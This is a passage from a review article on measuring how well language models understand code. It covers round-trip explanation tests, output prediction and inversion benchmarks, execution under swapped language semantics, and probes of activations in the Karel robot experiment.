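| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | −0.2 | 8.5% |

Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* scored equally well in the first column. But Nano 2 reached four-fifths of its score without a description, while more than half of the score for PaLM 2-S* came from its descriptions. PaLM 2-S did slightly worse with its own descriptions than without them.

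A lift near zero is ambiguous, as Allamanis and colleagues point out, because the description may be useless or the code may be easy to guess. Suppose a function named `smallest` returns the smallest item. The backward model writes it correctly from the name, so even a perfect description adds nothing. For the misnamed `largest`, which also returns the smallest item, the backward model would presumably write code for a maximum and fail. A correct description could then raise the score from 0 to 1. The lift is therefore most informative on code with misleading names, which none of these round-trip studies set out to test.

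The lift also mixes two skills, describing code and writing code from a description. A model can score badly because it lacks either one, and when the same model does both jobs, the score doesn't separate them. Across the seven models, round-trip scores on HumanEval correlated at 0.96 with ordinary scores for writing code. Allamanis and colleagues offer this as evidence that the test is valid, and it is valid for their purpose of evaluating coding models with little effort. But the correlation is a reason for caution in using the test to measure how well a model explains code, because much of the difference between models may come from how well they write it.

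### The misnamed function on a round trip

The test can be used to distinguish a false explanation of `largest` from a true one, but not a statement of what the function returns from a paraphrase of its lines.

| Explanation | Code it would probably produce | Result on [3, 1, 2] | Matches the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns the largest item." | `return max(items)` | 3 | No |
| "Returns the smallest item." | `return min(items)` | 1 | Yes |
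| "Keep the first item as best; replace it whenever a later item is smaller; return best." | The same loop | 1 | Yes |
| "Finds the best item in the list." | Depends on the backward model | 1 or 3 | Perhaps |

The paraphrase in the third row omits the fact that the result is the smallest item, and it also passes the usual safeguards against copying. It is 86 characters long, within the limit of 128. Muennighoff and colleagues delete any run of 20 or more characters that an explanation shares with the code, but this paraphrase has no shared run that long.

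Teachers ran into the same difficulty with students. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) had GPT-4 write code from each of 6,380 explanations that students had written in exams for an introductory programming course, then graded the explanations by running unit tests on the code. These grades agreed only moderately with those of human graders, mostly because the automatic grades were too lenient towards low-level descriptions. For a function that returns an average, GPT-4 wrote correct code from answers that described dividing the sum by the length, but the human graders rejected those answers because they wanted the student to say "average". The same disagreement occurred for a function that returns the larger of two numbers.

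Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, respond by asking students for a function name instead of a paragraph, because a name has little room for a list of steps. The same request might work for models. If a model sees `largest` with its name removed and answers `smallest`, it has at least made a claim about what the function returns, although it could have based that answer on recognising a familiar loop.

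### Rebuilding obfuscated programs

Another way to make paraphrase harder is to forbid it in the instructions. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) did this in a round trip called LINT, designed to measure how interpretable a program is. An "explainer" is told to describe the program without programming jargon or line-by-line description. If a "verifier" finds jargon or programming-language keywords in the explanation, the explainer tries again. A "reconstructor" then writes five programs from the explanation, and the researchers keep the score of the best one. GPT-4 played all three roles.

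The first test used ten programming tasks in C, such as sorting a list or finding a square root. Each task had a readable program and a deliberately confusing one that had won a prize in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten readable programs and none of the obfuscated ones.

Both programs in one pair list the subsets of a set of items. The obfuscated version calls itself twice for each item to reach every combination. GPT-4's explanation instead described a single pass from the end of the list to the beginning that marks items as "normal" or "greater than normal". The explanation reads like an orderly procedure but leaves out the recursion that produces the subsets.

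The prize-winning programs are extreme cases. For a more gradual test, Bashir and colleagues used 20 policies, which are programs that choose a player's moves, for the small strategy game MicroRTS. A search algorithm had written the policies, and the researchers added lines that did nothing, 10 at the first level of obfuscation and 23 at the second. They then checked how often the rebuilt policy got the same result as the original (win, draw or loss) against ten opponents.

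| Policy compared with the original | Matches with the same result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from an explanation of the original code | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 70.5% |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 49.0% |
| A different policy, picked at random from the same 20 | 61.5% |
| Written by GPT-4 with no explanation | 42.0% |

The last row serves much the same purpose as the uninformative comment in the forward lift. Measured against it, the explanation added 42 points for the original code and only 7 after the heavier obfuscation. After that obfuscation, a randomly chosen policy would have been a better guide to the original than the explanation was. The added lines never affect the play, so an explanation based on the policy's behaviour should not have got worse. The reconstructor may have caused some of the loss, though, if it handled longer or more confusing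 explanations badly.

The decline was smaller for ten policies that people had written in Java, from 95% to 84% and then 80%, even though the researchers added more useless lines to these. GPT-4's training data presumably contained far more code in Java than in the small special-purpose language used for the other policies.

Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *The Code Barrier*, tested reconstruction more directly. They obfuscated 250 Java programs in three separate ways: renaming variables, adding dead code (code with no effect), and replacing numbers and strings with expressions that compute them while the program runs. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, had to write a clean version of each program, which the researchers compiled and ran. They conclude that some models could identify the obfuscation technique but had limited ability to reconstruct the underlying logic.

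Their detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion. On programs with renamed variables, the best models' clean versions passed the tests up to 90% of the time. But in this task the model works directly from the code rather than from an explanation, so it can keep every operation and only improve the names. Nikiema and colleagues found that code which passed the tests often remained partly obfuscated. When they also required GPT-4o's description of the clean version to match its description of the original, the average success rate was 22.7% for renamed variables, 16.3% for dead code and 12.7% for hidden values.

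Descriptions of the obfuscated programs also got worse. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.6 points after renaming and 21.4 points after hiding values, but by only 6.2 points after adding dead code. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about each model's own explanations because, according to the paper's method section, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from code that the other models had cleaned up. A bad description could therefore come from a mistake in the cleanup.

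### Results from newer models

The largest recent set of results comes from *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), in which 11 models summarised 500 Python functions. *SONAR* used one backward model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for all the summaries, so a model that explains well no longer loses points for coding badly, as it did in the 2024 design. Replacing Gemini with either of two other models shifted individual scores by about 0.05 on average and left the ranking of summaries much the same.

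They also replaced unit tests with fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs automatically. The score is the share of inputs on which both programs give the same output. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.87. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. Phi-3.5 Mini, a far smaller model, scored 0.82.

These scores are much higher than those from 2024, but they are on a different scale. A program that gives the wrong output on a tenth of the inputs scores 0 under the older method and 0.9 here. A false explanation can also earn partial credit. For example, "Returns the largest item" would match the real behaviour of `largest` on every list that has only one item or whose items are all equal.

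Dristi and Dwyer also report no score without the summary, so it is hard to say how much the summaries contributed. The backward model received each function's name, input names and types, and output type. More than half of the functions came from HumanEval and another old public benchmark, so Gemini may have learned some of them well enough to rebuild them from their names. Dristi and Dwyer list such prior knowledge among the threats to their results. It might also help explain why such a small model did nearly as well as the large ones.

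Round-trip scores usually match people's judgments of which explanation is more correct. Two annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries and agreed on the more correct one in 84. In 96% of those 84 pairs, the round-trip score was higher for the summary they chose. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the summaries by reading them alongside the code, gave that summary the higher score in 60% and 51% of the pairs. Ties counted as disagreement, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, running code seems to be a better check of an explanation than having a model score it.

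Dristi and Dwyer also detect paraphrase by having three models write three programs each from the same summary and measuring how much the nine programs differ. "Returns the smallest item" leaves the programmer free to use `min`, a loop or a sort, whereas the line-by-line paraphrase should produce nearly the same loop nine times. They call this measure abstraction and score it from 0 to 1. Most modern models scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Gemini's summaries often listed the code's steps and reused its words, which preserved the behaviour but left little choice in how to implement it.

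Asking models for more abstract summaries, or showing them examples, raised abstraction by up to 10 points and left correctness about the same. So models describe code step by step at least partly because the prompt asks only for a summary. CodeT5, a small older model, wrote more abstract summaries than most, but they were less correct, so high abstraction alone isn't a sign of insight.

The results are very different for code from real projects. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 buggy methods from five open-source Python projects, then rewrite the methods from the descriptions. It wrote ten versions of each method from general descriptions and ten from precise ones. Only one of the 400 versions from general descriptions gave the same test results as the original, compared with eight of the 400 from precise descriptions. About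 three in ten versions stopped with an error when run.

The 98% figure is not an error rate for explanations. Hamidi and colleagues wanted the new versions to differ, because they use them as artificial faults for evaluating test suites. They counted a version as different if even one value differed in any test. The methods also relied on other parts of their projects that the backward model didn't have access to. The original methods contained bugs, so a description of what a method was meant to do could lead to a correct program, which the tests would count as different. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Still, the study suggests that high scores on short, self-contained functions are weak evidence about explanations of ordinary software.

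### Filling the gaps from habit

A backward model always uses knowledge that isn't in the explanation. From "sorts the list with merge sort" it can write a complete program, though the explanation describes none of the algorithm's steps. People also leave out details that others can fill in, and this is fine when the original is a standard merge sort. But the forward model could have written the phrase from the function's name, and the test would still count it as a success.

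In one of Hamidi and colleagues' examples, the model had a smaller gap to fill. The original method turns text into a Python comment by putting `#` in front, followed by a space unless the text begins with a space or one of the marks `!`, `:`, `#`, `'` and `%`. GPT-4o-mini's description didn't say which marks count, and the backward model guessed `-`, `=` and `*`. Given "!note", the original returns "#!note" but the new version returns "# !note", an error the tests could catch. If the original had used a more common set of marks, the same incomplete description might have passed.

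The reconstructor may also have guessed correctly in LINT. In the policy that Bashir and colleagues present as a representative example, each instruction to train a unit includes a direction, such as `Up` for workers and `Left` for light units. The rebuilt policy contains the same directions, but they can't have come from GPT-4's explanation, which doesn't mention them. They might have come from the description of the language, which the reconstructor also received, or from luck, since it had five attempts and only the best one counted.

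Using the same model in both directions makes such guesses more likely to match, because the backward model fills in by default the same details that the forward model leaves out. Allamanis and colleagues chose this arrangement so that one model's style wouldn't cause errors in another. A fixed backward model gives a fairer comparison between explainers, but a strong one will also fill in more of what they leave out.

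### Weak tests and noisy rebuilding

A wrong explanation can pass if the tests don't exercise the part it gets wrong. Allamanis and colleagues sampled code fragments from open-source projects and found that about 40% could be deleted without changing any test result, even though the tests ran those lines. They discarded these fragments, since any description would have passed as long as the resulting code ran. Each remaining fragment affects at least one test, but the tests may not cover everything it does.

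In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) measured how often unit tests miss differences between programs. They had models write about 10,000 solutions to the Less Basic Python Problems, which Khatib and colleagues also used. For each solution that passed the unit tests, another model searched for inputs on which it behaved differently from the reference solution. The model found such inputs for about 18% of these solutions, after allowing for differences that don't matter. In one case, two programs for counting a word in a text disagreed only when the text contained certain Greek letters. *Faultless* (2026), a tool for comparing programs, is also based on the view that passing unit tests is too weak a standard for equivalence.

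Stricter checks have the opposite problem, rejecting explanations over differences that nobody cares about. On an empty list, `largest` raises an `IndexError`, while `min(items)` raises a `ValueError`. Whether "returns the smallest item" passes on that input depends on whether the researcher counts the type of error as behaviour, which Allamanis and Yin chose not to do.

A model can also fail to rebuild a program from a correct explanation. GPT-4 scored 86.6% on HumanEval, so it failed on 13.4% of the problems even with a description written by a person. Over a whole benchmark, such failures affect all models and the average is fairly stable. Allamanis and colleagues repeated their HumanEval experiment ten times and found a standard deviation of 1.11 percentage points. A single failure on one function is much weaker evidence about the explanation.

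Khatib and colleagues compared summaries by eye in their mutation tests because a backward model may write the usual version of a program even when the summary describes an unusual one. Suppose a summary correctly reports that a merge sort checks for a length greater than 2. A backward model that has seen thousands of merge sorts may write 1 instead, and the summary would fail the test despite being accurate. The same tendency helps vague explanations of ordinary code pass.

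A variant of the test avoids some of this noise by using edits. The forward model sees code before and after a change and describes the difference. The backward model then applies that description to the old version, so it has to rebuild only the change. Allamanis and colleagues tried this on 1,000 edits from code reviews, and Gemini Pro reproduced the edit exactly 12.9% of the time with its own description and 0.5% without one. Requiring an exact match is strict, because an equivalent edit written differently fails. The forward model also has an easier task, since it sees both versions and only has to spot what changed.

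### The step that works out the answer

If a model can rebuild a program from its explanation, then the explanation, together with the model's own knowledge and any surrounding code, contains enough information to reproduce the program's behaviour on the inputs tested. That may be enough for documentation or for instructions to another model. With a good baseline and thorough tests, a successful rebuild is strong evidence that the explanation is accurate.

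A successful rebuild is not evidence about the forward model's activations. A short script with no neural network could use fixed rules to convert each Python statement into an English sentence, producing explanations such as "Set `best` to the first item. For each remaining item, if the item is less than `best`, set `best` to the item." Short functions could be rebuilt from these explanations almost every time, even though the script has no activations.

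Failure to rebuild the program doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of it, either. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, StarCoder scored 0% because it answered requests for an explanation with more code. Other models wrote explanations that were cut off at the length limit. The score doesn't show what those models had encoded about the programs. This round trip starts and ends with code, whereas some researchers build round trips that start from activations and try to recover them from text.

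For `largest`, the forward model can translate the loop into English one phrase at a time, and the backward model can translate the English back into Python the same way. The Python interpreter then runs the new function on [3, 1, 2], which returns 1. Only the interpreter has to compute that result.

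## Can a model run or invert a program that it can explain?

Researchers can also ask the model to predict what a program returns. This is usually harder than describing the code, which a model can do by paraphrasing one line at a time. To work out that `largest([3, 1, 2])` returns 1, the model has to keep track of `best` and compare it with each new item. A description can also leave out a difficult detail, whereas a predicted output is either right or wrong.

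Predicting a program's output is in one respect easier than explaining the program, because a prediction has to be right for only one run, while an explanation has to be true of every run. A prediction can also be right by chance. A model that picks an item from the list at random as the output of `largest([3, 1, 2])` has a one-in-three chance of being right.

Researchers have used several versions of the task:

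| Task | What the model receives | What it has to work out | Example with `largest` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | A program and an input | The output | [3, 1, 2] gives 1 |
| Input prediction | A program and an output | An input that produces it | For 1, the list [4, 1] would do |
| Execution under changed rules | A program and new meanings for its symbols | The output under those rules | If `<` meant "greater than", [3, 1, 2] would give 3 |
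| Inversion | A function and one of its outputs | The only input it could have come from | Impossible, since many lists give 1 |

Inversion needs functions such as lossless compression, in which each output comes from exactly one input.

These tasks mainly provide evidence about whether a model represents a program's behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because researchers see only the model's answer and any reasoning it writes down.

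### Describing a step and then missing it

Early models often explained code better than they could run it. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Code?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used their CodeMind framework to test ten models on 5,395 Python and Java programs. They told the models to work through each program statement by statement before predicting its output. GPT-4 correctly predicted 72.6% of the outputs, GPT-3.5 54.2%, and StarCoder2, the best open model, 41.0%.

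In one example, GPT-3.5 had to predict the output of a function that it had written itself. The function finds the smallest number in a list and returns the item whose index is that number. On [2, 5, 4, 3], the smallest number is 2, so the function returns the item at index 2, which is 4. GPT-3.5 correctly described every step in general terms, including the final lookup. But when it applied the steps to this list, it found the 2 and didn't do the lookup.

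Another program adds the numbers from 2 to 6, except the one closest to zero, for a total of 18. The open model Magicoder explained the program correctly but predicted a total of 10. Liu and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether Magicoder understood the code as well as it explained it.

Models could not always run the programs they had written, either. The researchers had each model solve problems from HumanEval, then asked it to predict the output of its correct solutions.

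| Model | Problems solved | Outputs predicted for its own correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.5% | 54.6% |
| Magicoder 7B | 70.4% | 57.6% |

DeepSeek-Coder solved slightly more problems than GPT-3.5 but was far worse at predicting what its own solutions would return. Comparing only the code the two models wrote would not reveal this difference.

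### Correct predictions with wrong reasoning

A model can also make a correct prediction through unsound reasoning. For *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had experts read the reasoning behind every correct prediction that nine models made on 479 programming contest solutions. The experts didn't know which model had written which response. They counted reasoning as sound if it correctly described how the program got from the input to the output.

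| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Some answers are easy to guess. One function checks whether a string matches the joined first letters of a list of words. For the string "a" and the words "an" and "apple", it compares "a" with "aa" and returns `False`. CodeGemma gave the correct answer with flawed reasoning, but a random guess between `True` and `False` would be right half the time.

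The researchers also told most models when an answer was wrong and asked them to try again. GraniteCode first answered `True` to the same question, so `False` was the only option left for its second attempt. Its explanation for the new answer was that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this response as an example of sound reasoning, so their experts may have been too generous, and the true shares of flawed reasoning may be higher.

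In their main example of sound reasoning, SemCoder traced a run of a function correctly but explained the function wrongly. The function builds a set of `n` positive integers, skipping any number that would add up to `target` with one already in the set, and returns their sum. SemCoder described it as summing the first `n` positive integers that are no greater than `target`. For `n` = 3 and `target` = 3, that description gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the function skips 2 and returns 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The test used `n` = 1 and `target` = 1, where the loop never starts, and SemCoder predicted the right output.

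The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from the end of 2025, show that some language models can predict what short programs return. Part of their success may come from recall, since the contest problems had been public since 2024 and may have been in the training data.

The same study tested whether models' predictions stay correct after edits that preserve a program's behaviour. The most dramatic drops came when the researchers unrolled loops, moving the last one or two passes out of the loop and writing them as separate code. GPT-5.2 fell to 29.0% and Gemini 3 to 29.6%. These drops may reflect the scoring, because every model, good or bad, kept between about a quarter and a third of its original score, as one would expect if only about three in ten programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest counted as failures. Gemini 3's fall to 68.1% after variables were renamed is harder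 to explain this way, because almost every program has a variable to rename. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the same edit.

### Changing what the symbols mean

Researchers can make recall much less useful by changing the rules of the programming language. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with a small version of the language C and included its formal rules in the prompt. The rule for addition looks roughly like this:

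⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ + v₂

σ stands for the current values of all the variables, and the arrow stands for one step of execution. In the swapped version of the language, `+` subtracts, so the condition becomes v₃ = v₁ − v₂. The symbol `<` means "greater than", and under these rules `largest` would return the largest item. Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script.

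The researchers first checked that the models could read the rules by having them match formal rules to plain-English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100%, even on the swapped rules. The models then had to predict the final value of every variable in 162 short programs, whose variables had random names.

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
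| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |

Llama 3.3 could match the swapped rules to correct descriptions, but it almost never got the right result when applying them. Although the underlying rules were equally new in both cases, most models did much worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, evidently because the symbols' usual meanings interfered.

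Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is some of the best evidence in these studies that a model can work out behaviour from rules. A memorised answer would usually be wrong once the operators had changed, and the variable names were uninformative. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, the model scored 69% under the standard rules and 26% when the operators' meanings were swapped.

These long programs also require a lot of calculation, so a model that knows the rules might still make a mistake. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, designed a task called PrEx to reduce this problem. The model only has to decide whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule responsible. They took 491 working programs and made five faulty versions of each, with errors such as dividing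 by zero or using a variable that doesn't exist.

On the short programs, the best open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, scored 97% to 99% under the standard rules and 71% to 81% with swapped meanings. Most of the test doesn't depend on the swap, so these scores may hide a larger decline on the part that does. Of the five errors, only division by zero directly involves an operator whose meaning changed. Using a nonexistent variable, for example, is an error whatever `+` means. But once `*` means division, `3045 * 0` stops the program, and a model that still reads `*` as multiplication would miss the error.

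One-sixth of the test programs divide by zero, so missing all of them would lower the score by 16.7 points, which is most of the decline. Marinov and colleagues found that models recognised these errors less often after the swap. A model could therefore score near 80% overall while failing almost completely on the rule that matters. PrEx shows that reducing the amount of calculation doesn't remove the influence of familiar meanings, at least in these open models.

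### Running a function backwards

Inversion tests whether a model can use a rule in both directions. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* presents RoundTripCodeEval, a benchmark built on four standard methods of compressing text. The simplest is run-length encoding, which replaces each run of a repeated character with that character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2".

For each method, the models face four tasks. They compress a text when they can see the compression code, and decompress one when they can see the decompression code. They also have to do each job when they can see only the code for the opposite one. The benchmark has 250 inputs, and the researchers tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. QwQ 32B did best, with these shares of exactly correct answers:

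| Method | What it does | The two compression tasks | The two decompression tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | Counts repeated characters | 32.0% and 36.8% | 26.1% and 35.0% |
| LZW | Replaces recurring strings with numbers | 15.5% and 16.2% | 9.2% and 9.3% |
| Arithmetic | Turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1 | 12.6% and 18.3% | 1.9% and 2.2% |
| Huffman | Gives common characters shorter codes | 0% and 0% | 4.3% and 4.7% |

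Most of the other models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact answer less than 3% of the time even on run-length encoding.

The researchers report that models often pass each task separately but fail the full round trip of compressing a text and then recovering it, which they take as a sign of "mutually inconsistent internal representations". But they give no score for the round trip, and the low scores in each direction already make failure likely. If a model compresses correctly 32% of the time and decompresses correctly 26% of the time, and the two are independent, it will do both correctly only about 8% of the time. To show inconsistency, the researchers would need to find that models fail the round trip more often than their separate error rates predict.

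Success on these tasks doesn't necessarily show that a model inverted the code, either. The prompt for run-length encoding names the method and describes its output as pairs of characters and counts. A model that knows the method can decompress the text without reading the function. A newly invented function would be a better test of inversion.

The researchers also trained QwQ 32B on step-by-step accounts of real program runs. They describe the gains as modest, but for LZW the chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts rose from 13–19% to 63–88%. The scores after training probably come from few inputs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is still a reason to doubt that the original failures reflected a fixed inability, although the score for Huffman compression stayed at 0%.

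### From a failed run to a missing representation

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* concludes that current models lack the "internal coherence" needed to reason reliably about code in both directions. This fairly describes how these 15 models perform, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about their activations, which nobody examined. Inferring what a model represents from its performance assumes that a model that represented the rule would also apply it correctly through a long calculation.

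The benchmark's results count against that assumption. On run-length encoding, 18 of 19 models succeeded with the string "QWERTYUIOP", but for some DNA sequences of about 100 letters or more, none did. The rule is the same for both inputs, but a model has many more chances to miscount or lose its place in the longer ones.

A small error rate can produce this pattern. If a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and the mistakes are independent and never cancel out, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, it would complete 20 steps correctly 82% of the time, but 180 steps only 16% of the time. GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake in one CodeMind example. It correctly calculated how two variables changed on each pass through a loop, but simulated one pass too many and answered 15 instead of 10.

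The number of steps isn't the only cause of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% under standard rules on programs with a median of 180 steps, so its error rate per step must have been far below 1%. It scored 69% on the machine-generated programs, which had a median of 190 steps but over seven times as many lines. Finding the right line in those programs may have been harder than carrying out the step.

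A model may also fail because it has to answer without working through the problem first. RoundTripCodeEval prompts models to answer without writing out their reasoning, although some, such as QwQ, reason before answering anyway. For Huffman compression, the reference function returns the compressed data first and the table of codes second, so a model that answers directly has to produce the data before it has written down the codes the data depend on. Failure here doesn't show that the model has no representation of how Huffman compression works.

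Written reasoning can make a model much better at predicting what a program computes. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 29% of final values under standard rules when it answered directly, and 75% when it reasoned step by step. Once the model has written that `best` is now 1, it can read the value back from the text instead of working it out again. Success with written reasoning therefore shows that the model can carry out the steps one at a time, but not that its activations held the result when it finished reading the program.

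The notation used for the rules also matters. The researchers wrote the swapped rules in two formal notations, one of which splits execution into smaller steps. QwQ 32B scored 71% with the coarser notation and 7% with the finer one. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that QwQ couldn't follow swapped rules at all.

Strict scoring can also make a model look less capable than it is. In PrEx, one model recognised that a program computed a remainder after division by zero, but its answer counted as wrong because it gave the number of the neighbouring rule. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for the complete trace of each short program, including every rule applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 25% to 32% of the traces exactly right under standard rules, even though it predicted the final values almost perfectly.

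A model that represents a rule correctly could still miscount a long string, so a miscount is weak evidence about what it represents. It is more informative when a model can pick out the correct description of a swapped rule but keeps getting results that fit the old one. This pattern suggests that the old meaning controls the calculation, even if the activations also represent the new one.

Most of the failures come from small open models or from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they shouldn't be assumed to apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Even a model that predicts every output correctly may not use that ability when it explains code. For example, the version of `largest` that starts with `best = 0` returns 0 for every list of positive numbers. If a model discovers this only by writing out a run on [3, 1, 2], an explanation it wrote before the run can't have used the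 result.

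## Can a program's behaviour be read from the model's activations?

A model's wrong predictions about a program's behaviour are weak evidence that it doesn't represent that behaviour. Probes test this more directly because they use the model's activations instead of what it writes. But even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, in an explanation or anywhere else.

### How probes work

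Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode the final value of `best` in the function `largest`. The researcher calls the function on thousands of lists and records the true value each time with an ordinary Python interpreter. The model reads the text of the same calls, and the researcher saves its activation at one layer and one position, such as the last token. Each example then consists of an activation h and a correct answer. A linear probe gives every possible answer c a score,

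s_c = w_c · h + b_c

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w_c and b_c on some of the examples, while the language model stays fixed. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on the remaining examples.

That percentage means little without a baseline, because a probe can be right by chance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) therefore compares its probes with a random choice among the values visible in the prompt, which is a stricter baseline than a random choice among all the values a probe could predict.

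The probe might also learn the task itself, with little help from the activations. A common check is to train an identical probe on random labels. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, subtract this control probe's accuracy from the real probe's and call the difference selectivity. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) likewise retrains its probes on shuffled labels. It is also useful to compare the probe with a classifier given only the program's text. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the activations may hold little more information than the text does.

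### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard released the founding experiment on program states in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their grids were 8 × 8, and their version of Karel had five commands: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. The robot stays in place if `move` would take it into an obstacle.

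They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five starting grids to get five final grids. The training text consisted of these pairs of grids followed by the program, without the grids in between. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch, only to predict the next token. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

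The probes tried to recover the intermediate states that the training text had left out. Before the model wrote each command, the researchers saved its activations, averaged over all the layers. They then executed the command to see where it took the robot. From the activations, a probe had to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

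score = (position × direction × obstacle)^(1/3)

After the first command of a program, the best probe correctly identified 93.3% of positions, 89.1% of directions and 79.5% of obstacles, for a score of about 87%. Over all commands, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a small neural network with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

A probe that always gave the more common answer about obstacles would be right at least half the time, so the change in these scores during training is more informative than the scores themselves. For the first half of training, the model wrote correct programs only about 10% of the time. In the last quarter, its success rate rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose with it.

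The model could have memorized some states from its training text, where they appeared as the final grids of other programs. Jin and Rinard could test this because every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never included the result of a shorter one. If the model had relied on memorized states, accuracy should have jumped at six commands. Instead, the best probe's accuracy on position fell steadily, from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight. The weaker probes showed such a jump for direction, so the model probably memorized some directions and computed the rest.

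### Could the probe be running the program?

A more serious objection is that the activations might contain only a syntactic record (the starting grid and a list of the commands so far), and that the probe itself learns to work out the robot's position from this record.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations encode the robot's state or only a list of commands from which a probe could compute it. They gave the commands new meanings, ran the same programs under those meanings to get new states, and trained new probes to predict those states from the original activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe learned the real ones. If they encode the robot's real state, the new probe has to convert that state into a different one, and should do worse. Random labels couldn't distinguish these cases, because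 no probe could compute random positions from a list of commands. Accuracy would collapse even if the activations held only the list.

They tried two sets of new meanings. The "flip" version swaps left and right turns. The "adversarial" version changes every command, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Take a robot that faces north in open space and runs `turnRight`, then `move`:

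| Meanings | After `turnRight` | After `move` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | At the start, facing east | One square east, facing east |
| Flip | At the start, facing west | One square west, facing west |
| Adversarial | One square north, facing north | One square north, facing west |

The new probes did worse in every case:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
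| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations hold more than a record of the text. The larger gaps in the adversarial result aren't necessarily stronger evidence for this, because the comparison isn't quite fair. The two marker commands don't affect anything the probe has to predict under the original meanings, but they turn the robot under the adversarial ones, so four of the five commands change its direction instead of two. That task may be harder even for a probe that works from a plain list.

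The flip version avoids this problem because left and right are mirror images, so a probe working from a list should find both versions equally hard. Its gaps are only 1.7 to 5.9 points. But a small gap would also be expected if the activations encode the real state, since a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the real one. The gap was near zero early in training and grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. This is good evidence that training put something about the real meanings into the activations.

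The gaps don't show that all of the 82.3% comes from a representation of the robot's state. A probe with two hidden layers scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered. A probe that powerful can evidently infer a lot from whatever the activations contain, which supports Harding's preference for linear probes.

### Reading a program instead of writing one

In the main experiment, the model was writing a program, and the final grids in its prompt showed where the robot had to end up. By contrast, a model that explains code is given a program someone else wrote, but not the program's result.

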